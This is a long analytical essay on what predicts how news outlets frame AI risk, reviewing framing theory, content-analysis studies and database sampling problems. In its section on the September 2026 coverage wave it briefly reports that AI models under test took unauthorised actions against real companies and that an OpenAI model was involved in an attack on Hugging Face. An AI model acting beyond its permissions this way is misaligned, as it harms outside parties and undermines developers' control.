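# What predicts how news outlets frame AI risk

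## What it means to frame AI risk, and what might predict it

In the study of news, framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject in a way that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. In covering the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), one outlet may write repeatedly about the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, while another writes about lending software that turns down Black applicants, call-centre workers who lose their jobs, or faked videos of politicians. Researchers compare these choices through content analysis, in which people or computer programs sort a large set of articles by fixed rules and count how many fall into each category. They want to know how much outlets differ, and whether an outlet's country, politics or funding, or the reporter who wrote the article, predicts the difference.

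Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that coverage influences which AI risks the public and policy-makers take seriously, and that newspaper articles supply many of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. If the press in one country neglects a danger, people who use press reports to assess risk will tend to neglect it too.

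### What a frame is

The American communication scholar Robert Entman gave an often-cited definition in *Framing* (1993). He wrote that people who frame "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and so promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and how to remedy it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can make a point salient by putting it high in the story, repeating it, or tying it to a symbol that readers already know. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

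Entman allowed that one sentence can do several of these four jobs, that many sentences do none of them, and that a frame need not contain all four. Anyone who counts frames therefore has to decide how many of the four elements an article must have before it counts as containing a frame. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) instead examines each element separately, a method borrowed from the communication researchers Jörg Matthes and Matthias Kohring.

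Entman also stressed omission, and drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 22 percent took it. Researchers call this equivalency framing, because the two wordings are logically the same. It is rare in news about AI, where reporters usually frame a story by giving readers different facts. For example, one may write about lost jobs and another about a chatbot's false answers. This is called emphasis framing, and *Computational frame analysis revisited* argues that frame analysis has to include it to capture what journalists do.

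Some scholars prefer a narrower definition. De Vreese and Lecheler, in *Framing Theory*, note that scholars have never agreed on one definition, and prefer an older one, in which a frame is a "central organizing idea or story line". Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, keeps Entman's definition but reports other scholars' complaint that definitions based on salience are "too loose to have practical value". To address this, she uses four tests from Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson: a frame has recognisable ideas and language, journalists commonly use it, it is easy to tell from other frames, and people besides the researcher can see it. The complaint is fair, because if every emphasis counted as a frame, every subject heading would too, and the term would add nothing.

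Content analysis is also limited to frames in the text, even with better definitions. Entman located frames in the communicator, the audience and the surrounding culture as well, and he warned that a frame in the text does not guarantee any influence on what readers think.

### Topic, mention and tone

Suppose that a phone company replaces 500 support staff with a chatbot, and that four articles appear the next day.

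| Article | Contents | Risk frame | Tone towards AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business brief | Savings, share price, timetable; the last line notes that a union fears more cuts | None | Favourable |
| Profile of dismissed staff | Unpaid rent; managers who put profit first; a call for a law on consultation | Labor | Unfavourable |
| Admiring column | The chatbot outdoes the staff, so most such jobs will go; the state should pay for retraining | Labor | Favourable |
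| Refund investigation | The chatbot invents a refund policy and customers lose money; the company skipped its tests | Misinformation | Unfavourable |

All four articles cover the same topic, and a search for "chatbot" and "staff" would probably return them all. The business brief mentions a danger to jobs without discussing it further. The profile and the column describe the same danger but differ in their view of the technology. The profile and the investigation are equally hostile to the chatbot, for unrelated reasons.

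Researchers have confused topics with frames. Graves-Sandriman criticizes some studies for presenting lists of topics as frames, and cites work by Nguyen and Hekman as an example. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) grouped 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* by vocabulary, then inferred a frame from the most prevalent words in each cluster. Shared vocabulary is good evidence that articles share a subject, but weaker evidence of whom their writers blame. The confusion is understandable, because topics and frames have similar properties. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) scored 15 concepts that language researchers use for viewpoints in text on properties such as how much of a text each one spans, and topics and media frames together formed a separate cluster.

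Passing mentions also inflate counts. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, found 2,594 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" or its German equivalents in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers. Their coders kept 1,588 and dropped the rest, more than a third of the sample, because those articles had no storyline about AI. Some were event tips, for example, and others only noted that a company works in the field. Passing mentions of a risk should be treated with the same caution. Nguyen and Hekman used word lists to count mentions of risks, which is a reasonable way to measure how visible a risk is but a poor way to measure how writers frame it.

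In 1993, Entman criticized coders who "simply tote up" positive and negative messages. Zai and colleagues had their coders record an article's frame separately from its position for or against AI, since any frame can carry either position. Frame and tone do go together to some extent. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) found that each frame tended to have its own typical sentiment, and that this pairing held steady from 2000 to 2017. But disaster coverage, expected to be negative, was roughly neutral on average because positive news offset the rest. Average tone can therefore hide the danger that readers were told about. Software that scores sentiment also measures the mood of the words, which can differ from the article's position. An article praising a program that detects tumours is full of grim words. Daffara and colleagues give the example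 of a text against a gun ban that is fearful and negative in nearly every phrase but firmly in favour of guns.

Actual coverage is harder to sort than the invented phone company example. In July 2026 Uber cut nearly 10 percent of its customer service staff. *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026), a report on the technology site *Engadget*, led with the layoffs and described the service network in its summary as "hit by layoffs in favor of AI". *Uber cuts 10% customer service jobs in AI shift* (IANS, 2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, presented the same cuts as an efficiency push and quoted an internal message in which the company complained that its structure "had become fragmented" and made new AI hard to use. In that message, the company's structure is the problem and the job cuts are the remedy. Entman's four parts bring out this framing, which a topic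 label would miss. But the IANS article also set the cuts beside more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2026, so two careful coders could disagree over whether it also has a labor frame.

A headline can mislead, as in a story about Verizon, the American phone company. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) opens with the replacement of staff, but the harm in the headline is poor answers that enrage customers. That is a complaint about service, and it becomes a misinformation frame only if the writer shows that the answers were false.

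### Four frames for AI risk

The catastrophic frame presents AI as a possible cause of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A report that a model misbehaved in a laboratory test counts only if the writer connects the test to an outcome on that scale.

The bias frame presents AI as treating groups of people unfairly, and it covers complaints that have little in common politically. Allaham and colleagues found left-leaning American outlets reporting on mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour, and right-leaning ones reporting that ChatGPT's answers may be skewed against conservatives. A study that records only "bias", without noting which group the writer has in mind, could find no difference between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

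The labor frame presents AI as a threat to jobs, wages or working conditions. An article can use this frame even when it reports that jobs are coming back. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, reports a forecast by the research firm Forrester that companies will quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by rehiring offshore or at lower pay.

The misinformation frame presents AI as a source or spreader of false content, deliberate or not. It covers both a chatbot that invents a court case and a campaign that fakes a rival's voice. Other schemes group such cases differently. For example, the risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Allaham and colleagues used put disinformation under malicious use. "Misinformation" percentages from different studies may therefore cover quite different articles.

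Comparison with Zai and colleagues requires even more care, because they coded broad frames that could fit many technologies. They put extinction on the negative side of their "boon and bane" frame and job loss on the negative side of "economic consequences". Their "ethics and morality" frame includes both bias and claims that AI can reduce it. Their coders recorded every frame they found in an article, which is a sensible rule here too, since a single story about a hiring program can concern both discrimination and lost work.

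The four frames leave out privacy and surveillance, deliberate misuse such as cybercrime (unless the writer expects a catastrophe or the misuse consists of spreading falsehoods), the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, and environmental damage. Nguyen and Hekman counted surveillance and cybercrime among their four data risks, and had no category for jobs or extinction. A study limited to the four frames needs an additional code for other risks. Without one, an outlet whose coverage of AI risk is mainly about data centres and their water use will appear not to cover AI risk at all.

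### Where influence can enter

Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", meaning that it shows which interests competed to shape the text. Media researchers often sort those interests using Pamela Shoemaker and Stephen Reese's hierarchy of influences. The model has five levels: the individual reporter, the routines of the newsroom, the organisation and its owners, outside institutions, and the wider society. The teaching slides *Hierarchy of Influences Model* put information sources, advertisers and regulation among the outside institutions. They also stress that the model ranks no level above another, so researchers can use it to identify possible influences on a frame, but not to tell which ones matter.

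The table groups the candidate predictors by level. A predictor is a feature of an outlet, reporter or article that is associated with the frame, whether or not it causes the frame. The directions of association are only suspected, and some could be wrong.

| Level | Candidate predictor | Suspected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Technical training, or a past job at an AI company | More favourable tone; fewer bias and labor frames |
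| Newsroom routines | Beat, the subject area a reporter covers | Labor frames from business reporters, misinformation from politics, catastrophe from technology |
| Organisation and owners | Political leaning | On the left, bias by race or gender; on the right, bias against conservatives |
| Organisation and owners | An owner with money in AI | More favourable tone; fewer risk frames of any kind |
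| Outside institutions | Licensing deals, under which AI companies pay publishers to use their content | Fewer frames that put the paying company at fault |
| Outside institutions | Grants for reporting | More of whichever frame concerns the donor |
| Outside institutions | Invested sources, people quoted who have a stake in the AI they discuss | More favourable tone; the effect on catastrophic frames could go either way |
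| Wider society | Country | More labor frames where many people do outsourced service work |

Invested sources could push coverage in either direction. The heads of several AI companies signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, so a reporter who relies on them might write more about catastrophe and less about bias. Closeness to AI companies is hard to classify because it can involve a fact about the reporter (a past job at one), a routine (calling the same company contacts every week) or an outside institution (the company itself). Money is the most disputed predictor. Critics suspect both the companies that pay publishers and the donors who fund reporting on AI of influencing coverage.

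Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 British study by Brennen in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins looked at headlines a few years later and saw no strong polarisation. Moneycontrol Hindi's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026) illustrates the suspected effect of country. The headline is about AI replacing call-centre workers and India facing a heavy blow, a subject of obvious local interest. This is only one article, and other Indian coverage may take a different line.

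At every level, the researcher has to measure the predictor without looking at the articles. Daffara and colleagues separate the author and the outlet from the content of a text, partly because what is known about a source may not match what it publishes. If a researcher labels outlets left-leaning because they write about discrimination, the finding that left-leaning outlets write about discrimination is circular.

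### Predicting a frame and causing it

A feature can predict a frame without causing it. It predicts the frame if knowing the feature improves one's guess about the frame. It causes the frame if changing only that feature would change the frame the outlet uses.

Two hypothetical outlets each publish 100 articles on AI, and only one has a licensing deal. At both, business reporters use the labor frame in 40 percent of their articles and everyone else uses it in 10 percent. The business desk writes 80 of the articles at the outlet with the deal, so that outlet publishes 32 + 2 = 34 articles with a labor frame. At the other outlet the business desk writes 20, which gives 8 + 8 = 16. The deal therefore predicts a difference of 18 percentage points. If the desks were already that size before the deal, the deal caused none of this difference, and comparing only business articles would show 40 percent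 at both outlets. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here the mix of desks, makes a predictor look influential. Confounding can also hide an influence that exists.

Comparing only articles from the same desk can also mislead. If a publisher used money from its licensing deal to hire business reporters, the deal caused the extra labor frames by expanding the business desk, and a same-desk comparison would hide that effect. The article counts would be identical if the desk had already been that large before the deal. Only the date of the deal and the staffing records could distinguish the two cases, but they wouldn't rule out a third possibility, that AI companies prefer to sign with publishers whose coverage already suits them.

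The published studies mostly show only association, though their wording sometimes suggests more. Allaham and colleagues write of the "influence" of political orientation, but their chi-square tests compare the number of articles on each risk with the number expected if orientation made no difference. Such a test can show that orientation and risk coverage are related, but not why. Zai and colleagues used regression to "predict" each frame from the kinds of people who speak in an article, controlling for newspaper, date and article length. They rightly interpret the results as co-occurrence, because the frame may determine who speaks. A journalist who has decided to write about regulation, for example, may call a politician for that reason.

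Association is enough for some purposes. A risk assessor who wants a balanced set of articles needs to know which outlets neglect which dangers, and the reason hardly matters. But an editor deciding whether to sign a licensing deal needs evidence of causation, to know what the deal would change.

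## What studies of AI coverage found, from 2009 to 2026

Press interest in AI began to climb steeply in late 2009. Since then, some researchers have rated the tone of the coverage, some have counted mentions of particular dangers, and a few have done both. Their results can seem to contradict one another because the researchers measured different things.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

The longest series is in Fast and Horvitz (2016), *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which studied *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz took about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than three million articles, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale and ticked any hopes or concerns they saw from a fixed list. Over the whole period, optimistic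 articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one.

Some specific worries still grew. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about lost jobs rose sharply in the later years, and hopes that AI would improve work became rarer. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, and they counted a mention even if only one worker had marked it. They tested this rule on one concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it let in did not belong. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed those errors but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. A loose rule inflates the share in every year but does not by itself produce a rise, so the trend is more trustworthy than the share in any one year.

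Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied a wider set of five newspapers (*The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Post*). They searched for "artificial intelligence" in articles published between January 2009 and September 2018, and drew 399 at random, in proportion to how many each paper published each year. Three graduate students coded the articles. *The New York Times* dominated the sample because the search had found 1,475 articles there and 14 in the *New York Post*.

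Chuan and colleagues report that 52.9 percent of the articles discussed a benefit of AI and 47.6 percent a risk. The gap may be smaller, because they also sort the articles into 89 with risks only, 96 with benefits only, 99 with both and 115 with neither. By those counts, 195 articles discussed a benefit (48.9 percent) and 188 a risk (47.1 percent).

The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk or benefit. Misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any kind of benefit, while threats to human existence and runaway AI scored low. Framing also varied with an article's main subject. Among articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits, compared with about 34 expected by chance.

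The share of articles that touched on ethics rose late in the period, from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018. Most of these articles raised a general concern in the title, the introduction or the last paragraph and did not discuss it further. Ouchchy and colleagues, who studied only media coverage of AI ethics, also judged it shallow, though fairly realistic.

Nguyen and Hekman studied articles from their two newspapers and two technology sites from 2010 to May 2021. Using word lists, they found mentions of biased data or discrimination in 931 of the 3,098 articles (30 percent), surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621, and false information in 279. A chart in their paper shows 56.2 percent for bias, which is its share of the articles that mention at least one of the four risks. Bias came up in 69 percent of stories about government and regulation and 11 percent of stories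 about developing the technology.

They also found that tone became more critical over the decade and differed by outlet. *Gizmodo* was the most favourable, with an average score of 0.32, followed by *Wired* (0.08), *The Guardian* (−0.02) and *The New York Times* (−0.15). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. The gap between *Gizmodo* and *The New York Times* is about half the typical spread (standard deviation) of scores among articles in one outlet, so knowing an article's outlet would only slightly improve a guess about its tone.

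### Coverage after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and five Indian sites. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little more than sixfold, though the abstract reports a tenfold rise.

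Ryazanov and colleagues use "frame" in a linguist's sense, which is much narrower than Entman's. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind. The verb "warn", for example, calls to mind someone giving a warning and the thing they warn about. Software labelled the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, and the researchers picked out those to do with danger, deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one of these rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

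A sentence can contain a danger word without presenting AI as the danger, as when a bank uses AI to catch fraud. Two annotators therefore read 200 of the danger sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of them before the launch and 64 percent afterwards, and the other in 31 percent before and 67.5 percent afterwards. This is better evidence of alarm than the automatic count because two people read the sentences and found similar increases. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the danger sentences by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

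Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from the same months, January to May 2023, by theme. Many people read only the headline, so this is a reasonable way to study what casual readers see. But headlines often leave out qualifications that the article makes, so the results are not directly comparable with figures for whole articles.

Most of this research covers the American and British press. *The New York Times* is the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive studies that Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed, so general claims about how "the media" cover AI often rest heavily on that one newspaper. Exceptions include a comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues, and a study that compared *The New York Times* with *de Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil.

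### How much space each danger received

The table gives the nearest thing each study has to a measure of the four frames.

| Study | Catastrophic | Bias | Labor | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz, 1986–2016 | 231 mentions of lost control; share of AI articles more than tripled | No category | Sharp recent rise | No category |
| Chuan and colleagues, 2009–2018 | "Threat" the main topic of 34 articles (8.5%), a broader category | Coded, but not among the leading risks | Among the leading risks | No separate category |
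| Nguyen and Hekman, 2010–2021 | No category | 931 articles (30%) mention it | 93 articles (3%) mainly about automation and work | 279 articles (9%) mention it |
| Ryazanov and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Not separated from other broad threats | No separate figure | No separate figure | Deepfakes and fraud discussed, no separate figure |

Most of these figures count mentions or topics, so they probably overstate how often journalists used the frame in the full sense. Nguyen and Hekman's labor figure can also miss relevant articles, because it counts only those whose vocabulary is mostly about automation and employment. It includes articles that welcome automation but would leave out one on hospital software that spends three paragraphs on clerks losing their jobs. Chuan and colleagues' coders would have recorded those job losses. The two studies therefore don't conflict, even though Chuan and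 colleagues rank job loss among the leading risks and Nguyen and Hekman find few articles about it.

The catastrophic column has the weakest evidence. The only long series covers loss of control in one newspaper and ends in 2016, before chatbots. Nguyen and Hekman found that bias was the most common risk, but only among the four they looked for. None of the four studies reports what share of AI news has covered catastrophic risk since ChatGPT, the period when the argument about such coverage has been fiercest.

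### More reports of harm, but a smaller share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks press reports of harm from AI in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 14,857 entries by mid-May 2026. An incident is an event in which AI caused harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the monitor's introduction, incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news", though the decline has been slight.

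The number of stories about AI harms can rise while their share of AI coverage falls, if other AI news grows faster. For example, if 100 of 1,000 AI stories concern a harm one year and 300 of 3,500 do three years later, harm stories have tripled but their share has dropped from 10 to 8.6 percent. Whether a reader thinks the press has become more alarmist will depend on whether they remember the number of alarming stories or the proportion.

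However, the monitor is a poor measure of frames. It counts events, so a scandal that 500 outlets report is still one entry. Software labels the events, sometimes oddly. It classified a Brazilian bank's system for blocking fraudulent calls as an incident, with the explanation that the system prevents harm, and a fundraising round by the weapons company Anduril as a hazard. The monitor also depends on which events editors choose to cover. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would reduce that dependence.

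Coverage can also shift from one danger to another without changing the overall share. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes and finds that some took up a growing proportion of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. The themes include synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

Reports in the AI Incident Database changed similarly. According to Time magazine, reports of AI misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. A scheme like MIT's counts a faked video of a politician as malicious use, though a reader would expect to find it under misinformation, so these figures don't show that the misinformation frame is fading.

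### Events as a predictor

An article's date may predict its frame as well as its outlet does. Fast and Horvitz noticed that AI coverage rose in late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI. (Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting.) The rise also followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, and Fast and Horvitz don't settle on a cause.

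ChatGPT's launch is the best-studied event, but the before-and-after comparison here is weakened by a change in the mix of outlets. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold. The danger figures pool all 18 sites. For example, one group of sites might use danger language in 36 percent of its AI articles and another in 53 percent, both before and after the launch. If the second group's share of the sample grew from 10 to 52 percent, the pooled figure would rise from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, which is the rise that Ryazanov and colleagues found. The real change in the mix was probably smaller, and it is unlikely to explain why AI became the source of danger in twice as many of the sentences. It could still account for part of the increase. Averaging the changes within each site would settle the question.

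Other events fell in the same six months. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology. The share of the semantic frame for warnings tripled after ChatGPT's launch. The letter and Hinton's warning may explain some of that increase, though they might have drawn less notice without ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that the launch caused the changes.

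On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends on 31 May, so it includes at most two days of the reaction, and Roe and Perkins's headlines end in the same month. Neither study can show whether the statement led outlets to focus more on catastrophe, though people sometimes cite research from that spring as if it could.

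### The wave of September 2026

In September 2026 the catastrophic frame reached the top of the evening news. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), in *Fortune*, dates the post to Monday 7 September. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) implies that it appeared a day later. Anyone counting articles by day would need to resolve this discrepancy first.

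Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan reports that this case differed because two people still at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

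Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the resignation drew so much attention because of what had happened before it. In his view, earlier warnings had not caught on, but conditions had changed by September: an OpenAI model had been involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and more people outside the industry were paying attention. If he is right, the same post might have produced only a handful of articles two years earlier, and a study that treats the resignation as an isolated cause will credit it with attention that earlier events had built up.

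Objections came from both the left and the right. Writing for NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, Bonilla (2026) complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that ABC and NBC had echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse". He suspected a media campaign for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. The three networks covered the same story in the same country on the same evening, so if they did frame it differently, the event cannot be the whole explanation. One critic's view of one evening is weak evidence, but independent coders could check it by reading the three transcripts without knowing which network each came from.

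The technology writer Karl Bode, writing from the left, argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the press's interest in doomsday distracts from regulators that no longer function. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he added that such talk helps companies exaggerate what their software can do and prepares the way for protectionist laws. He thought the press was neglecting harms such as pollution, damage to workers, and the automation of systems that already treat people badly. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect*, likewise argued that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction. Bode's political argument is almost the opposite of Bonilla's, but both expect AI companies to gain from the panic.

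Some of Bode's charges are too strong. He wrote that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence", and that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness. But Nolan quotes Coxon warning of self-improving superintelligence, which does not require awareness. There was also some evidence, since models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions against real companies without being asked to. These incidents show that developers cannot always control the systems they already have. The argument from there to human extinction takes several more steps, and it is fair to criticise reporters who left them out.

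Bode's complaint about neglected harms is more interesting to a content analyst because it can be tested. If catastrophic stories crowded out the others, the *number* of articles with bias and labor frames should have fallen in September. A fall in their share would not be evidence of crowding out, because a surge in one frame lowers the share of the rest even if their number stays the same.

The first argument for the coverage is that the warnings came from people at the companies building AI. Senior staff at one company had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training to investigate what their models had done. By ordinary news standards this is a major story, whether or not the fears are justified. The fears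 were also not new or confined to these companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe.

Ball's view that the industry imposed the story only partly fits these facts. When both of his former employers were preparing to sell shares to the public, Coxon said that neither was acting responsibly, which is hard to see as a planned advertisement. But Nolan also says the two companies have to balance public messaging about safety against winning customers, so it is quite possible that some of the talk about danger has a commercial motive.

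In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in *The Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) made a milder criticism that may be the most useful one to reporters: coverage of the debate leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Chuan and colleagues found something similar in the 2010s, when newspapers described existential threats in less detail than lost jobs.

These critics and defenders argue from examples and do not count articles. The size of the wave, how long it lasted and which outlets joined it are still matters of impression. September 2026 is also an unusually good opportunity to compare how outlets covered the same event, because the story reached so many newsrooms within days.

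### Hype or alarm?

Some critics say the press oversells AI, and others say it exaggerates the dangers. Both can cite research. In a review of earlier work, Ryazanov and colleagues report that most studies found coverage positive overall, and that Ouchchy and colleagues and Nguyen and Hekman found it becoming slightly more negative. Both can be true, as in *The New York Times*, where optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones while fear of losing control grew.

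The studies disagree more seriously about the years after 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a shift towards alarm, whereas the OECD finds that the share of AI news about harm fell slightly. Ryazanov and colleagues looked at the language of individual sentences on popular English-language sites for one year. The OECD counts events involving harm worldwide over several years, as a share of a total that includes every product launch and funding round. Both findings could be correct, because journalists could write about AI in more fearful language while a smaller proportion of the events they covered involved harm.

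A single scale from positive to negative also treats hype and alarm as opposites, which they often are not. An article warning that AI will soon outwit humanity is negative about the consequences, but it claims more power for AI than most advertisements do. This is the sound part of Bode's argument that doomsday talk flatters AI companies. Coders could separately record how powerful an article makes AI sound and whether the results it predicts are good or bad.

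Even then, the codes could not show that coverage is exaggerated, because that depends on how great the danger actually is. Two people could agree on the code for every article and still disagree about whether the press had been alarmist. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade could find the September coverage restrained, while Bode, who thinks the danger is imaginary, calls the same coverage a work of fiction.

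## Choosing which articles to count

Two teams can use the same definition of a frame and still report different percentages because they read different articles. Every step in building a sample, from listing outlets to deleting duplicates, makes some frames easier to find and others harder.

### Outlets and databases

Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription, including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, from their list of popular news sites because collecting paywalled text is technically difficult and raises legal and ethical problems. The remaining sites give a reasonable picture of free, popular news but none of subscription papers. A researcher studying what legislators read would want a very different list.

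A sample that includes many outlets can still depend heavily on a few of them. The final sample in Allaham and colleagues covers 105 sites in six countries, but *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli articles and the *Daily Maverick* 148 of the 206 South African ones. Any difference between Israel and South Africa in this sample may mostly reflect how those two publications differ.

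Researchers should also name the outlets for which they found no articles. Such an outlet may have ignored the subject, or the database may have failed to collect its pages. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026), a study of the 2024 European elections, lists the popular news sites for which its searches found no election stories.

The choice of database matters as much as the list. In *Evaluation of six news aggregator databases*, Gilbert, Kim and colleagues checked which American newspapers six library services hold. Two free alternatives cover the open web. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) indexes online news worldwide. Media Cloud is an academic archive of more than 1.8 billion stories, according to *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026).

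| Database | What it supplies | Notable gaps | What a sample from it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexis Uni (the academic version of LexisNexis) | Full text of many papers, including *The New York Times* | No *Washington Post*; only abstracts of *The Wall Street Journal*; only the last six months of the *Los Angeles Times* | *The New York Times*, among the big national papers |
| Factiva | Full text of all ten of the highest-circulation US papers | Few outlets that began online | Established newspapers |
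| ProQuest U.S. Newsstream | Full text of nine of those ten | *New York Post* indexed without text, and only to 2019 | Established newspapers |
| GDELT | Links and automatic labels, no article text | Pages that have vanished or sit behind a paywall when the researcher fetches them | Free sites and aggregators |
| Media Cloud | Searches full text, but exports only titles, dates and links | Sites that block its software | Outlets with working web feeds, in places its team has studied |

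Gilbert and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that only 14 of 47 outlets that began online appeared in any of four major library databases. A study of AI coverage that uses only these databases will therefore miss much of the specialist technology press. Free collections have limitations too. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares two of them for the first half of 2023. Each held roughly 100 million articles, but they shared only 5.4 percent of their web domains. MSN and Yahoo, which mostly republish other outlets' work, were among GDELT's ten largest sources.

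Databases also change without notice. Karstens, Soules and Dietrich, in *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases*, repeated identical searches in Factiva and Nexis Uni between February and October 2019. The counts usually changed by less than 1 percent from week to week, but once the number of Associated Press stories Factiva returned nearly doubled. A researcher could mistake such a jump for a change in coverage. Data can also be missing. Klimin (2026) reports in *ReGKG-2025* that GDELT's main file of article data has nothing from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July 2025.

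### Search terms and the main-subject test

Chuan and colleagues searched for the single phrase "artificial intelligence". This kind of search returns few irrelevant articles, but it misses stories about a welfare "algorithm" or a wrongful arrest after a "facial recognition" match if the reporter never writes "artificial intelligence". Those stories are often about bias, so a narrow search probably undercounts the bias frame.

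Allaham and colleagues selected articles using 40 terms, 31 from common phrases in *New York Times* articles about AI and nine from 2,724 articles linked to the AI Incident Database. The list finds many articles that a single phrase would miss, but it also skews the sample toward certain risks. "Deepfake" adds articles about fakery, "predictive policing" adds articles about discrimination, and "autonomous weapon" adds articles about war. No term is specific to extinction or layoffs, so articles about those dangers are included only if they contain a general term such as "artificial intelligence" or "ChatGPT". "Virtual reality" and "weapons system" must also have added many articles unrelated to AI.

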